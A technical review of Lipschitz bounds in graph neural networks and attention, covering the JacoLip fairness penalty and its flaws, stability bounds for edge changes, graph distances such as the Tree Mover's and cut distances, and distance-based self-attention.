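In 2012, Cynthia Dwork and co-workers turned the idea that similar people should receive similar treatment into a Lipschitz condition. A decision rule M assigns each person x a probability for every outcome. The rule is fair if

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for all people x and y,

where D measures the distance between probabilities and d measures how different two people are for the task at hand. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, for instance, their chances of approval may differ by at most 0.1.

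The main difficulty is choosing the distance d. Euclidean distance between feature vectors counts every feature equally, including those that should not affect a loan decision, such as a postcode or a hobby. A small Lipschitz constant with respect to that distance guarantees fairness only to the extent that the distance reflects relevant differences.

Graphs add a further problem. The Lipschitz constant for node features bounds how much the output changes between two versions of the whole feature matrix, whereas individual fairness compares two nodes in the same graph. Suppose nodes A and B share an edge, and so do C and D. A, C and D have feature 1, and B has feature 0. If each node takes its neighbour's feature, A receives 0 and C receives 1. The layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the features, but it treats A and C differently even though their features are identical. No constant for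 the whole feature matrix can prevent this. Either the distance d must also take neighbours into account, or the fairness condition must allow people to be treated differently because of their connections.

In 2021, Dong and co-workers proposed a version of individual fairness that depends only on rankings. If node i is more similar to j than to k according to a chosen reference, the network's output for i should be more similar to its output for j than to its output for k. Using rankings avoids having to put input and output distances on the same scale, but still requires a reference measure of similarity.

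### The JacoLip penalty

Jia and colleagues designed JacoLip to improve this ranking-based fairness. They begin with a theorem about the layers of a graph network. Let F_l be the number of features that layer l outputs for each node, and let r_lj be the length of the longest row in that layer's Jacobian at node j. The theorem is

Lip(f) ≤ max_j (F₁r₁ⱼ · F₂r₂ⱼ ⋯ F_Lr_Lj).

The formula multiplies the layers' values at each node, and the bound is the largest of these products over all nodes. The proof replaces the length of a vector with F_l entries by F_l times its largest entry, although √F_l would be enough. In the network for ACM, one of the citation data sets, the layers output 16 and 9 features, so these factors multiply to 144, whereas their square roots would give 12.

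Multiplying over layers can make the result very loose, so JacoLip differentiates the whole network at once. Let Jᵢ be the matrix of derivatives of node i's outputs with respect to node i's own features. The quantity to penalise is

P = maxᵢ ‖Jᵢ‖,

with the Frobenius norm. Each training step runs the network on the features and the graph, computes the usual cross-entropy loss, and differentiates each output column with respect to the features. It records the length of each gradient in a table with one row per node and one column per output. P is the length of the longest row. The optimiser then minimises the cross-entropy plus μP, where μ sets the strength of the penalty.

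A training step on a Facebook graph with 4,039 nodes took 0.297 seconds with the penalty and 0.284 without. An earlier method that bounds each layer of a graph network took 3.85 seconds. Jia and colleagues attribute their method's speed partly to avoiding second derivatives. However, a penalty on derivatives can change the weights only if the optimiser differentiates it again, and their published code keeps the information needed for that second differentiation.

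### What the penalty misses

P ignores how one node's features affect another node's output. Suppose two nodes share an edge and have no self-loops, so S has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The layer SX swaps the two nodes' features and has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. But neither output depends on its own node's feature, so both own-node derivatives are zero and P is 0. If the layer also multiplies the features by a weight of 1,000, its Lipschitz constant is 1,000 but P is still 0, so the penalty would not stop the weight from growing.

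The theorem fails on the same example if its Jacobians contain only the derivatives of each node's output with respect to its own input. It still fails if they include the derivatives with respect to all nodes' inputs. The formula then gives 1 for averaging on the star, where the gain in Euclidean norm is 10, and 10 for summing, where the gain in maximum norm is 100.

Self-loops keep P above zero, but it can still be far too low. If 101 nodes are all linked to one another and have self-loops, symmetric normalisation makes every entry of S equal to 1/101. With W = 1, the layer's Lipschitz constant is 1, but P is only 1/101. The penalty captures the smallest share of the layer's sensitivity at nodes with the most neighbours, where other nodes' features matter most.

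Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out derivatives between different nodes. They argue that including them would require computing a global constant, which is NP-hard, and that derivatives of a node's output with respect to its own features suit fairness better, because similar nodes differ by only a small change in their features. But the hardness result applies to the largest Jacobian norm over all possible inputs. At a single input, ordinary backpropagation can compute the derivatives between nodes, and the random-vector estimate used for other Jacobian penalties covers all of them in one backward pass. The fairness argument is stronger, but it assumes that two similar nodes also have similar neighbours.

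Unlike the formula for P, the published code sums each output over all nodes before differentiating. It therefore includes each node's effects on other nodes, and gives 1 in the example of two linked nodes. But effects of opposite sign can cancel in the sum. If each node's output is its own feature minus its neighbour's, the outputs are x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, which always sum to zero. The code then gives 0, although the layer's Lipschitz constant is 2.

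Like other gradient penalties, both versions act only at the training inputs. JacoLip penalises sensitivity, but its value cannot be used in a certificate.

### A small constant does not preserve rankings

Even a correct Lipschitz bound would not guarantee that a network preserves similarity rankings. A network that gives every node the same output has a Lipschitz constant of 0, but its outputs contain no ranking. Scaling down a network's outputs lowers the constant without changing any ranking by distance.

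A network can also reverse a ranking without magnifying any distance. For example, a network that keeps only the first coordinate of its input is 1-Lipschitz. If node i is at (0, 0), node j at (1, 0) and node k at (0, 2), then j is closer to i than k is in the input, but in the output k coincides with i and j is still at distance 1.

Preserving rankings requires a limit on shrinking as well as stretching. A function is bi-Lipschitz if, for some positive numbers a and b, every output distance lies between a and b times the input distance. The output distance from i to j is then at most b·d(i, j), and the distance from i to k is at least a·d(i, k). The order is therefore safe whenever

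d(i, k)/d(i, j) > b/a.

If b is twice a, the network preserves the order whenever k is more than twice as far from i as j is. JacoLip has no lower limit a. Jia and colleagues state that the ranking loss is proportional to a difference between outputs, but they do not derive this. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether their penalty improves rankings.

### Results on six data sets

Jia and colleagues tested JacoLip on node classification in the ACM citation network and two co-author networks, CS and Physics, and on link prediction in three social networks, BlogCatalog, Flickr and Facebook. They measured classification by accuracy, and link prediction by AUC, which reflects how reliably a model scores true links above false ones. They measured fairness by NDCG@10, which takes the ten nodes whose outputs are most similar to a given node's output and compares them with a reference ranking.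 The reference ranks nodes by the similarity of either their features or their positions in the graph. A perfect match scores 100, and the top of the list counts most.

The comparison includes three earlier fairness methods. Redress adds a ranking loss to training, InFoRM adds a loss based on the Lipschitz condition, and PFR alters the features before training. The table shows results for GCNs with feature similarity as the reference. Each cell gives accuracy or AUC first and NDCG@10 second, averaged over five runs.

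| Data set | Ordinary GCN | InFoRM | PFR | Redress | JacoLip | JacoLip with Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 72.49 / 47.33 | 68.03 / 39.79 | 67.88 / 31.20 | 71.75 / 49.13 | 72.37 / 49.80 | 71.92 / 53.62 |
| CS | 90.59 / 50.84 | 88.66 / 53.38 | 87.51 / 37.12 | 90.70 / 55.01 | 90.68 / 55.35 | 90.63 / 68.20 |
| Physics | 94.81 / 34.83 | 89.33 / 31.25 | 89.74 / 24.16 | 94.63 / 43.64 | 94.60 / 37.33 | 94.50 / 49.37 |
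| BlogCatalog | 85.87 / 16.73 | 79.85 / 15.57 | 84.25 / 16.37 | 86.49 / 17.66 | 86.51 / 17.70 | 85.91 / 18.02 |
| Flickr | 92.20 / 13.10 | 91.39 / 11.95 | 91.91 / 12.94 | 91.38 / 13.58 | 92.75 / 13.74 | 92.53 / 14.37 |
| Facebook | 95.60 / 23.07 | 90.26 / 23.23 | 87.11 / 21.83 | 96.49 / 29.60 | 96.21 / 29.47 | 96.11 / 30.07 |

On ACM, JacoLip raised the ranking score by 5.2 per cent and reduced accuracy by only 0.2 per cent. It raised the ranking score by 8.9 per cent on CS, 7.2 on Physics, 5.8 on BlogCatalog, 4.9 on Flickr and 27.7 on Facebook. These percentages are calculated from the raw scores because some of the percentages printed in the paper are wrong. For example, accuracy on CS rose from 90.59 to 90.68, which is a rise of 0.10 per cent, but the paper gives it as 0.90 per cent.

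JacoLip had a higher ranking score than the unregularised network in all 24 comparisons, which covered two architectures and two reference rankings for each data set. Some of the gains were tiny in absolute terms. On Physics with structural similarity, the GCN's score rose by 19 per cent, but only from 1.57 to 1.87 out of 100, so the ranking remained almost unrelated to the reference.

JacoLip alone did about as well as Redress on most data sets but clearly worse on Physics. InFoRM and PFR were generally less accurate than the ordinary GCN and often had lower ranking scores. Combining JacoLip with Redress gave the highest ranking score on all six data sets. The largest gain was on CS, where the score rose from 55.01 with Redress alone to 68.20.

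It is less clear that this gain comes from the smaller Jacobian. Jia and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty, μ, on CS:

| μ | Accuracy (%) | NDCG@10, features | NDCG@10, structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.59 | 50.84 | 18.29 |
| 0.1 | 60.18 | 37.67 | 4.11 |
| 0.01 | 89.96 | 48.98 | 10.66 |
| 0.001 | 90.96 | 63.56 | 19.62 |
| 0.0001 | 90.20 | 68.32 | 31.82 |
| 0.000001 | 90.18 | 66.26 | 19.42 |

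The accuracy column is for the runs with feature similarity. At the two strongest settings, the penalty made both rankings worse than they were without it. This agrees with the argument that shrinking the outputs does not preserve rankings.

The weakest penalty, 0.000001, should have almost no effect, yet the feature ranking score stays at 66.26 instead of returning to 50.84. The runs with a penalty probably also include Redress, since their best scores nearly match those of the combination in the main results. But Redress alone scored only 55.01, so weakening the penalty a hundredfold kept about 11 of the 13 points that the combination had gained over Redress alone. Something else in the training set-up probably accounts for part of the feature result. The structural score does fall back as the penalty weakens, which is better evidence that the penalty itself helps.

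The results for SGC, a graph network without activations, suggest that some gains come simply from shrinking the weights. SGC computes f(X) = SᴷXW, so node i's own-node Jacobian is the i-th diagonal entry of Sᴷ times Wᵀ. On a fixed graph, P and the quantity computed by the published code are then both constant multiples of the Frobenius norm of W. For SGC, JacoLip therefore only shrinks the weights, much as weight decay does.

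One of JacoLip's best results with this architecture is on ACM, where accuracy rose from 68.40 to 73.84 and the ranking score from 55.75 to 62.00. With structural similarity as the reference, JacoLip's accuracy on the same graph was only 69.28. The penalty uses neither reference, so the two JacoLip accuracies must come from different settings or runs. A comparison with carefully tuned weight decay would show how much JacoLip adds for networks with activations.

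Jia and colleagues also tested Shi and co-workers' method, which computes proven local bounds for ordinary networks, as a regulariser on the Facebook dataset. With a graph auto-encoder, which learns to reconstruct links, it nearly matched JacoLip's feature ranking score (27.40 compared with 27.44). However, its AUC was 3 points lower, its structural ranking score was 8 points lower, and each step took 11 times as long. A penalty that is quick to compute can therefore be more useful than a proven bound for improving rankings. JacoLip is worth trying as an addition to Redress, with μ chosen on validation data and small values included in the search.

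### Earlier Lipschitz bounds for graph networks

In *Promoting Fairness in GNNs*, an earlier version of the JacoLip paper, Jia and Zhang (2023) claim that no previous research had investigated Lipschitz bounds for graph networks. The abstract of a workshop version, *Stabilizing GNN for Fairness via Lipschitz Bounds*, makes a similar claim. But NIFTY had already included such a bound, though a faulty one, in 2021. In the same year, *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Probabilistic Lipschitz Constraints* bounded graph filters, and Dasoulas and co-workers published a Lipschitz normalisation for graph attention.

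The final version of the JacoLip paper cites the work on attention and a 2023 paper on Lipschitz regularisation of graph networks against attacks. Yaning Jia was first author of the 2023 paper and also co-wrote JacoLip. But the JacoLip abstract still describes the use of Lipschitz bounds to stabilise graph networks as unexplored. It is more plausible that JacoLip was the first to use a Lipschitz-style penalty for ranking-based fairness on graphs.

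### Steadying adversarial fairness training

*Stable Fair Graph Representation Learning with Lipschitz Constraint* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a Lipschitz bound to stabilise training. Its method, SFG, aims for group fairness, meaning similar outcomes for groups defined by a sensitive attribute. SFG builds on adversarial methods that generate masks to hide features that reveal the attribute. These masks are uncertain and change during training, which makes the classifier's accuracy and fairness unstable.

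SFG limits how much these changes can affect the classifier's output. The slides for *Stable Fair Graph Representation Learning with Lipschitz Constraint* show SFG combining the two weight matrices of each layer into W_self + cW_agg, where the number c depends on the graph. SFG then limits the norm of the product of these combined matrices, which is at most the product of their norms. It enforces this limit with the same kind of blockwise projected subgradient algorithm that Juvina and colleagues use.

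The norm of the product of the weight matrices is a valid Lipschitz bound for a ReLU network only under further conditions, such as non-negative weights. Without them it can be too low. For example, the network |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the product of its two weight matrices is 0. Getting a guarantee from SFG, as well as steadier training, therefore requires checking that the weights satisfy such a condition.

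SFG also changes which nodes influence the loss. It subtracts a threshold η from each node's loss, sets negative results to zero, and averages the squares. With η = 0.5 and losses of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, only the third node contributes. Nodes that the network already fits very closely no longer affect the loss, so the pursuit of fairness doesn't make the network overfit them.

Chen and colleagues report that SFG trained stably on three real-world data sets and was fairer and more accurate than other adversarial methods. The Lipschitz limit cannot produce group fairness by itself. The function f(x) = x is 1-Lipschitz, but if x is 0 for everyone in one group and 1 for everyone in the other, a threshold of 0.5 accepts one whole group and rejects the other. The masks have to remove that difference between the groups, while the limit only keeps the classifier stable.

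## When edges change or graphs differ in size

Feature-only bounds hold the aggregation matrix S constant, so they do not cover edge changes such as a deleted citation or a new friendship. An edge is either present or absent, so a change to an unweighted graph cannot be arbitrarily small. Node numbering is arbitrary, so two different adjacency matrices can describe the same graph. If two graphs have different numbers of nodes, their matrices cannot be subtracted. Differences in numbering or size require a distance between whole graphs, but edge changes on a fixed set of nodes need only a distance between matrices.

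### Edge changes on a fixed set of nodes

No finite Lipschitz constant can cover edge changes unless the features are bounded. For example, in a graph of two nodes with self-loops, the symmetrically normalised adjacency matrix S is the identity if the nodes are not connected, and has 0.5 in every entry if they are. The two matrices differ by 1 in spectral norm. If the features are (1, −1), a layer SX outputs (1, −1) without the edge and (0, 0) with it, a change of √2. If the features are (1000, −1000), the same edge changes the output by 1000√2.

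For bounded features, one gets a bound by replacing S with the new matrix S′ one layer at a time. Suppose that both matrices have a spectral norm of at most 1 and that the network uses ReLU without offsets. The features entering a layer are then no longer than ‖X‖ times the norms of the earlier weight matrices, and the later layers magnify the change by at most their own norms. Adding up the L replacements gives

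‖f(X, S) − f(X, S′)‖ ≤ L · ‖W₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖ · ‖X‖ · ‖S − S′‖.

For the two nodes, this bound is √2, which is exact. It is much looser on a large graph because ‖X‖ includes the features of every node. If each of Cora's 2,708 papers has a feature vector of length 1, ‖X‖ is about 52, even though changing one edge affects only the papers near it.

The theorem of Detering and colleagues for weighted links has the same weakness. Its term for link changes contains √(nd), where n is the number of nodes and d the largest number of features per node. One example is a two-layer tanh network that sums over 100 nodes with 16 features each, all between −1 and 1. Its weight matrices have norm 1, and each node has at most three incoming and three outgoing links of weight at most 1. For a change of norm 1 in the links, the theorem bounds the output change by about 303. But every output entry lies between −1 and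 1, so two outputs can differ by at most 80 in norm.

For averaging, the theorem applies only if the set of links stays the same. Suppose a node has one neighbour, with link weight 1, and gains a second link of weight 0.001. The average divides by the number of neighbours, so the first neighbour's contribution halves, however weak the new link is.

These bounds are useful when an attacker can choose among many edge changes. Cora, for example, has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes, so there are about 6.7 × 10¹² ways to add or delete two edges. For one known change, no bound is needed, because running the network on both graphs gives the exact difference.

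### Stable filters lose detail

The numbering of a graph's nodes is arbitrary, so Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro (2019), in *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks*, compare two graphs' matrices under the relabelling that brings them closest together. They study graph filters, which scale each eigenvector of S by a factor h(λ) that depends on its eigenvalue λ. Changing the graph changes the eigenvalues, so a filter is stable only if h does not vary too quickly with λ.

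How quickly it may vary depends on how one measures the change. In their relative model, the new matrix is S + ES + SE, and the size of the change is ε = ‖E‖. If E is ε times the identity, every edge weight grows by a factor of 1 + 2ε and every eigenvalue λ moves by 2ελ. Large eigenvalues move furthest, so h must be flattest there. Gama and colleagues therefore require

|h(λ₁) − h(λ₂)| ≤ 2C · |λ₁ − λ₂| / |λ₁ + λ₂|

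for some constant C, and call such filters integral Lipschitz. For a graph with N nodes, the filter then changes by at most

2C(1 + δ√N)ε,

plus terms of order ε². The number δ measures how far the eigenvectors of E differ from those of S. It is zero for uniform scaling, and Gama and colleagues also identify a wider family of changes for which C alone controls the stability on any graph. If a network has one feature per node and its filters never magnify, the changes from its layers add up, so L layers multiply the bound by at most L.

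The condition on h limits which features the filter can separate. With C = 1, the filter's responses to eigenvalues of 0.1 and 0.6 can differ by up to 1.43, but its responses to 10 and 10.5 can differ by at most 0.05. The overview *Graph Neural Networks* (2020) concludes that such filters can be as selective as one likes at low eigenvalues but cannot separate features at high ones. Lowering C makes the filter more stable but less selective.

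Activations recover some of the lost detail. Suppose two nodes are linked and S is the Laplacian, the diagonal matrix of degrees minus the adjacency matrix. S has eigenvalue 0 for (1, 1) and 2 for (1, −1). ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), which is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), so part of the signal moves to the low eigenvalue, where a stable filter in the next layer can detect it. The recovery is only partial because (−1, 1) leaves the same low part as (1, −1), so that part can't be used to tell them apart. Gama and colleagues conclude that graph networks can be both stable and selective, while linear filters cannot. A companion paper, *Stability of Graph Neural Networks to Relative Perturbations* (2019), trains a network for movie recommendation while controlling its stability.

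The theorem is more useful for designing filters than for producing certificates, because it does not give a value for the ε² terms, which matter for real edge changes. For example, deleting the only edge in a two-node graph corresponds to E = −½I, so ε = ½. The relative model cannot represent adding that edge back, because S is then zero and so is ES + SE.

### The Tree Mover's Distance

Counting the edits needed to turn one graph into another gives a simple distance, but it ignores where each edit takes place. A network's output may change far more when a hub loses an edge than when a peripheral node does. *Tree Mover's Distance* (Chuang and Jegelka, 2022) defines a distance that follows the network's own computation and has three steps.

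1. Build a computation tree for every node. The tree of depth 1 is the node itself. Each further level attaches the neighbours of the current leaves, so a node can appear many times.
2. Compare two trees. Take the distance between the features at their roots, and add a weight w times the cost of the cheapest one-to-one matching between the subtrees below. The cost of matching two subtrees is again their tree distance. If one root has fewer subtrees, blank trees, consisting of a single node with feature zero, make up the number.
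3. Compare two graphs by the cheapest matching between all their trees, again adding blank trees if one graph has fewer nodes.

For example, suppose two unconnected nodes each have feature 1, and we then join them by an edge. With depth 2, each tree in the graph with the edge has one child that its counterpart in the original graph lacks. The distance between that child and a blank tree is 1, so the distance between the graphs is 2w. If both features were 1000, it would be 2000w. Because this distance grows with the features, it avoids the problem in the two-node example with self-loops, where the output change grew but the matrix change did not.

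Their Lipschitz theorem concerns the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds ε times the sum of the neighbours' features to each node's own and then applies a learned function φ. Here ε is a fixed setting of the network. After L such layers, the network sums over all nodes and applies a final φ to get one output h. If the functions have Lipschitz constants K₁, …, K_{L+1}, then

|h(G) − h(G′)| ≤ K₁ ⋯ K_{L+1} · TMD(G, G′),

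where the trees have depth L + 1 and the weights w come from Pascal's triangle. The reason for these weights is visible in a two-layer network whose functions φ leave their input unchanged. It computes x + 2εAx + ε²A²x, so immediate neighbours count 2ε and two-step walks count ε². Weights of 2ε for the first level and ε/2 for the second reproduce these numbers.

The theorem also requires the functions φ inside the layers to map zero to zero, which its statement omits. Adding an isolated node with feature zero does not change the distance, because it is identical to a blank tree. But if the first layer uses φ(x) = x + 1, the new node contributes 1 to the sum. Networks with offsets therefore need a correction, or an extra feature that is always 1 in place of the offset.

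Chuang and Jegelka also bound the distance for particular edits. The bound for deleting an edge depends on how many branches pass through the edge's two ends. In the two-layer example with ε = 1 and all features equal to 1, deleting the only edge between two nodes lowers the output by 6, and deleting one of the 100 edges of a star lowers it by 204. Their formula gives bounds of 8 and 206, each 2 above the actual drop.

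This makes the theorem one of the few results on edge changes that give usable numbers. In a two-class problem where the sign of h decides the class, every graph within a distance of |h| divided by the product of the constants gets the same prediction. But the branches multiply with depth and degree, so the guarantee is most promising for shallow networks on small, sparse graphs such as molecules.

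Computing the distance with exact matching took 0.34 seconds for one pair of molecules of about 30 nodes each, and 32 seconds for one pair of proteins of about 284 nodes each. At that speed, comparing all pairs among 1,000 such proteins would take about 185 days on one processor.

The experiments mostly test whether the distance is meaningful, not whether the bound is tight. A standard classifier based only on the distance reached 92.2 per cent accuracy on MUTAG, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, compared with 89.4 per cent for a GIN. On PROTEINS, the classifier reached 75.2 per cent and the GIN 76.2. The results varied by several points between random splits of the data, so neither dataset clearly favours one method.

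Chuang and Jegelka also perturbed graphs at random and found that the output changes stayed below a line they had calculated from the largest ratio of output change to distance in a sample of graphs. This ratio is an estimate of the Lipschitz constant, not a proven bound, so the line's closeness to the data is no evidence that the product K₁ ⋯ K_{L+1} is close too.

Chuang and Jegelka ran a more telling test of whether the distance predicts how much accuracy a network loses on unfamiliar graphs. They trained three-layer GINs to predict whether chemicals cause cancer in one group of rodents, such as male mice, and tested them on the other three groups. The loss of accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with the distance between the groups' data, compared with 0.49 for an earlier distance that compares node features after rounds of averaging. They then sorted 1,000 protein graphs by size into eight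 sets. The correlation was 0.97 for networks trained on the largest graphs and 0.83 for those trained on the smallest. Each of these two figures is based on only seven test sets, but the distance clearly reflects something that affects the networks' accuracy.

### Comparing graphs of very different sizes

The Tree Mover's Distance suits networks that sum over nodes, since every extra node adds to the distance. Networks that average can give almost the same output for a graph of 1,000 nodes and one of 10,000, so a distance that grows with every extra node is far too large for them. Edit distance has this problem too, and it can also be too large for graphs of the same size. If a coin toss decides every edge, two graphs with 1,000 nodes differ in about 250,000 edges under any fixed numbering of the nodes, even though their large-scale structure is the same.

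The cut distance solves both problems by comparing how densely groups of nodes are connected. It first turns each graph into a graphon, a function W(x, y) on the unit square. For a graph with n nodes, one divides the interval from 0 to 1 into n equal parts and sets W to 1 where the two nodes share an edge and to 0 elsewhere. The cut norm of a difference W − V is then

‖W − V‖_□ = sup |∫_{A×B} (W(x, y) − V(x, y)) dx dy|,

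where A and B range over all sets of nodes. The cut distance is the smallest such value over all ways of rearranging the nodes. Adding one edge to a graph with n nodes moves it by only 2/n².

Levie (2023), in *A graphon-signal analysis of graph neural networks*, extends the distance to graphs with node features f and proves that, for a network Θ,

‖Θ(W, f) − Θ(V, g)‖_□ ≤ L_Θ(‖f − g‖_□ + ‖W − V‖_□).

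The theorem requires bounded features, Lipschitz message functions and an aggregation that sums over neighbours and divides by n. Dividing by n makes the sum an integral of W against a bounded function, and the cut norm of a change in W limits how much this integral can change, on average over the nodes. The constant L_Θ does not depend on the graphs' sizes, but it grows exponentially with the number of layers.

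The distance is also poorly suited to sparse graphs. If each of 2,708 nodes has four neighbours, deleting every edge moves the graph by only 4/2,708, or about 0.0015. This is consistent with the theorem, because a network that divides by n gives those edges little weight, but the theorem does not apply to a GCN, which divides by degrees and does depend on them. The cut norm of the output is also an average over nodes, so one node among 1,000 can change its output by 1 while the norm changes by only 0.001. The theorem therefore cannot certify the prediction for a single node.

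Levie applies the theorem to sampling, where one runs a network on k randomly chosen nodes instead of a huge graph. The expected cut distance between the graph and the sample is below 15/√(log k), and multiplying this by the network's Lipschitz constant bounds the expected difference in output. Cut distances between graphons never exceed 1, so the distance bound is informative only when log k exceeds 225, which takes more than 10⁶⁷ nodes even with logarithms to base 2. Levie names this very slow rate as the theory's main limitation. The result proves that sampling works in the limit, but it can't be used to choose a sample size.

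The cut distance also separates some graphs that no message-passing network can distinguish. In both a ring of six nodes and a pair of separate triangles, every node has two neighbours, so if all nodes have equal features, their computation trees are the same. The standard Weisfeiler–Leman test, which repeatedly colours each node according to its own colour and those of its neighbours, cannot distinguish these graphs either. An upper Lipschitz bound still holds in such cases, but a small difference in output does not imply a small cut distance.

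*Fine-grained Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks* (Böker, Levie and colleagues, 2023) defines distances between graphs without features. Two graphs are close under these distances exactly when all networks with a given depth and Lipschitz constant produce close outputs for them. This equivalence does not depend on the number of nodes. The result guarantees only that a δ exists for every ε, with no formula for δ, so it gives no constant relating graph distance to output difference.

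*Generalization, Expressivity, and Universality of Graph Neural Networks on Attributed Graphs* (Rauchwerger, Jegelka and Levie, 2024) extends the result to graphs with features. Its distance compares computation trees, as the Tree Mover's Distance does, but each neighbour has weight 1/n, and an unmatched neighbour adds its weight to the distance instead of an amount based on its features. This distance is computable in polynomial time. The space of all such graphs, together with their limits, is also compact, meaning that for any chosen distance, there is a finite set of graphs such that every other graph is within that distance of one of them. The paper uses this to prove that message-passing networks can approximate every continuous function on that space.

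The table gives the four distances for two cases. In the first, all n nodes have feature 1, and a new edge joins two isolated nodes. The tree-based distances are for one layer, with ε = 1 for the Tree Mover's Distance.

| Distance | One new edge | Ring of six and two triangles |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 1 | 4 |
| Tree Mover's Distance | 2 | 0 |
| Cut distance | 2/n² | above 0 |
| Rauchwerger and colleagues | 2/n² | 0 |

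A Lipschitz constant that holds for every graph size can be useful when only the features change. Nerem and colleagues use theirs to find how coarsely they can round random node features. With d features between 0 and 1, rounding each to the nearest of m evenly spaced levels changes the expected output by at most L√d/(2m), where L is the Lipschitz constant with input changes measured by the largest change at any node. For L = 10, one feature and 1,000 levels, this bound is 0.005 for graphs of any size. The calculation compares two inputs on the same graph, so it doesn't bound the difference in output between graphs of different sizes.

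### Keeping different graphs apart

Böker and colleagues' equivalence considers all networks at once. A single network may still map two distant graphs to nearly the same output, and excluding this requires a lower limit for that network. *On the Hölder Stability of Multiset and Graph Neural Networks* (Davidson and Dym, 2024) measures how well a function f preserves distances by asking for positive constants c and C and exponents α and β with

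c · d_X(x, x′)^α ≤ d_Y(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ C · d_X(x, x′)^β.

The left-hand side is called lower Hölder and the right-hand side upper Hölder. If both exponents are 1, f is bi-Lipschitz. A larger α gives a weaker guarantee at small distances. For example, with α = 2 and c = 1, inputs 0.01 apart may have outputs only 0.0001 apart.

Summing over neighbours causes this loss. If a layer applies tanh to each neighbour's feature and adds the results, two neighbours with features 1.01 and 0.99 give almost the same sum as two neighbours with feature 1, because the rise from one nearly cancels the fall from the other. The sums differ by only about 0.00006. For a small shift t instead of 0.01, the difference is proportional to t², and adding more smooth units does not change this. Davidson and Dym note that sums with smooth activations can distinguish all multisets (collections that may contain repeats)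 but are never lower Lipschitz. Depth can make the guarantee worse because the exponents of successive layers multiply, so three layers with exponent 2 guarantee only exponent 8.

With ReLU, the two sums are identical unless some unit switches on or off between 0.99 and 1.01. A finite network has finitely many switching points, so some pair of different multisets always has the same sum, and no lower Hölder guarantee can hold for all inputs. In numerical tests, however, wide ReLU networks preserved distances at least as well as smooth ones, probably because a wide network has many closely spaced switching points and only very small differences fall between them.

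*FSW-GNN* (Sverdlov, Davidson and colleagues, 2024) replaces the sum with a sorting method. It projects the neighbours' features onto several directions, sorts the values along each one, and describes each sorted list by its Fourier coefficients. Sorting gives (0.99, 1.01) in one case and (1, 1) in the other. These lists differ by about as much as the features do, so the differences no longer cancel.

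In his doctoral thesis, *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks*, Sverdlov (2026) proves that the resulting network is bi-Lipschitz for the Tree Mover's Distance and for a second distance that replaces relabellings with weighted averages of relabellings. The theorem covers graphs up to a fixed size with features from a closed and bounded set. For the Tree Mover's Distance, no node may have feature zero, since such a node is indistinguishable from a blank tree under that distance. Networks that aggregate by summing are never bi-Lipschitz in this sense.

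In tests that required carrying information between nodes up to 15 steps apart, FSW-GNN stayed 100 per cent accurate on two kinds of graph, while standard networks gradually failed as the number of steps grew. Sverdlov attributes this to the preserved distances. That is plausible, since information that shrinks at every layer eventually disappears. However, the comparison changes the whole aggregation method, so it does not isolate the effect of the lower limit. FSW-GNN is also somewhat slower than standard networks.

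The theorem proves that both constants exist but doesn't give their values, and *FSW-GNN* leaves estimating them to future work. Preserving a similarity ranking depends on the ratio of the upper constant to the lower one, and nobody yet knows even the order of magnitude of that ratio for a given FSW-GNN.

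## Attention, text and curved spaces

A graph convolution combines the features of neighbours with fixed weights. Attention, the main operation of transformers, computes its weights from the features, and its standard form has no finite Lipschitz constant.

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector. A self-attention layer then replaces every vector with a weighted average over the whole sequence. In the standard dot-product form, token i gives token j the score

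sᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ)·(W_K xⱼ)/√k,

where k is the length of the vectors being multiplied. The weight Pᵢⱼ is exp(sᵢⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(sᵢₗ) over all tokens l, a rule called softmax. The output for token i is the sum of Pᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ over all j.

### Why dot-product attention has no finite constant

Suppose there are three tokens, each a single number, and every weight matrix is 1. The first output is then the average of the tokens with weights proportional to exp(x₁xⱼ). For the tokens (0, c, −c), all three weights are 1/3 and the first output is 0.

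Raising x₁ slightly has two effects. The first token counts for a third of the average, which contributes 1/3 to the derivative. The weights also shift from −c towards c, which contributes the variance of the three tokens, 2c²/3. The derivative of the first output with respect to the first token is therefore

1/3 + 2c²/3.

This is 67 at c = 10 and 6,667 at c = 100, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs. Larger changes are amplified too, and at c = 10, raising the first token from 0 to 0.1 moves its output from 0 to about 5.8.

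Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved this for every p-norm and any number of dimensions, provided the weight matrices are nonzero. The result still holds when offsets are added to the queries W_Q xᵢ and the keys W_K xⱼ. They also linked the result to unstable training, which is most likely when some token vectors are close to zero and others are large.

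### Scores based on distance

Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with a negative squared distance, so the score is −‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖²/√k. A faraway token then gets almost no weight, so it barely changes the average. In the three-token example, the same derivative is at most about 1.65 for every value of c.

The queries and keys must share the matrix W. Suppose instead that the query multiplies a token by 1 and the key multiplies it by −1. For the tokens (10, 0, −20), the first token's query is equally close to the other two tokens' keys and far from its own. The derivative of its output with respect to that token is about −200, and its magnitude grows without limit as the tokens are scaled up. The proof also requires an extra factor of WWᵀ/√k in the output.

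For N one-dimensional tokens and unit weights, the resulting bound in the maximum norm is 4w + 1, where w solves w·exp(w + 1) = N − 1. It is 2.85 for three tokens and 18.7 for 1,000. The Euclidean bound is √N times as large, or about 591 for 1,000 tokens.

Kim and colleagues measured the drop in performance on character-level prediction of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The table gives the best test loss (lower is better) at a fixed learning rate. In the last column, each attention layer's output is divided by the layer's Lipschitz bound in the maximum norm.

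| Layers | Dot-product | Distance-based | Distance-based, divided by its bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.061 | 1.168 | 1.246 |
| 8 | 1.017 | 1.024 | 1.079 |
| 10 | 1.025 | 1.019 | 1.072 |
| 12 | unstable | 1.008 | 1.060 |
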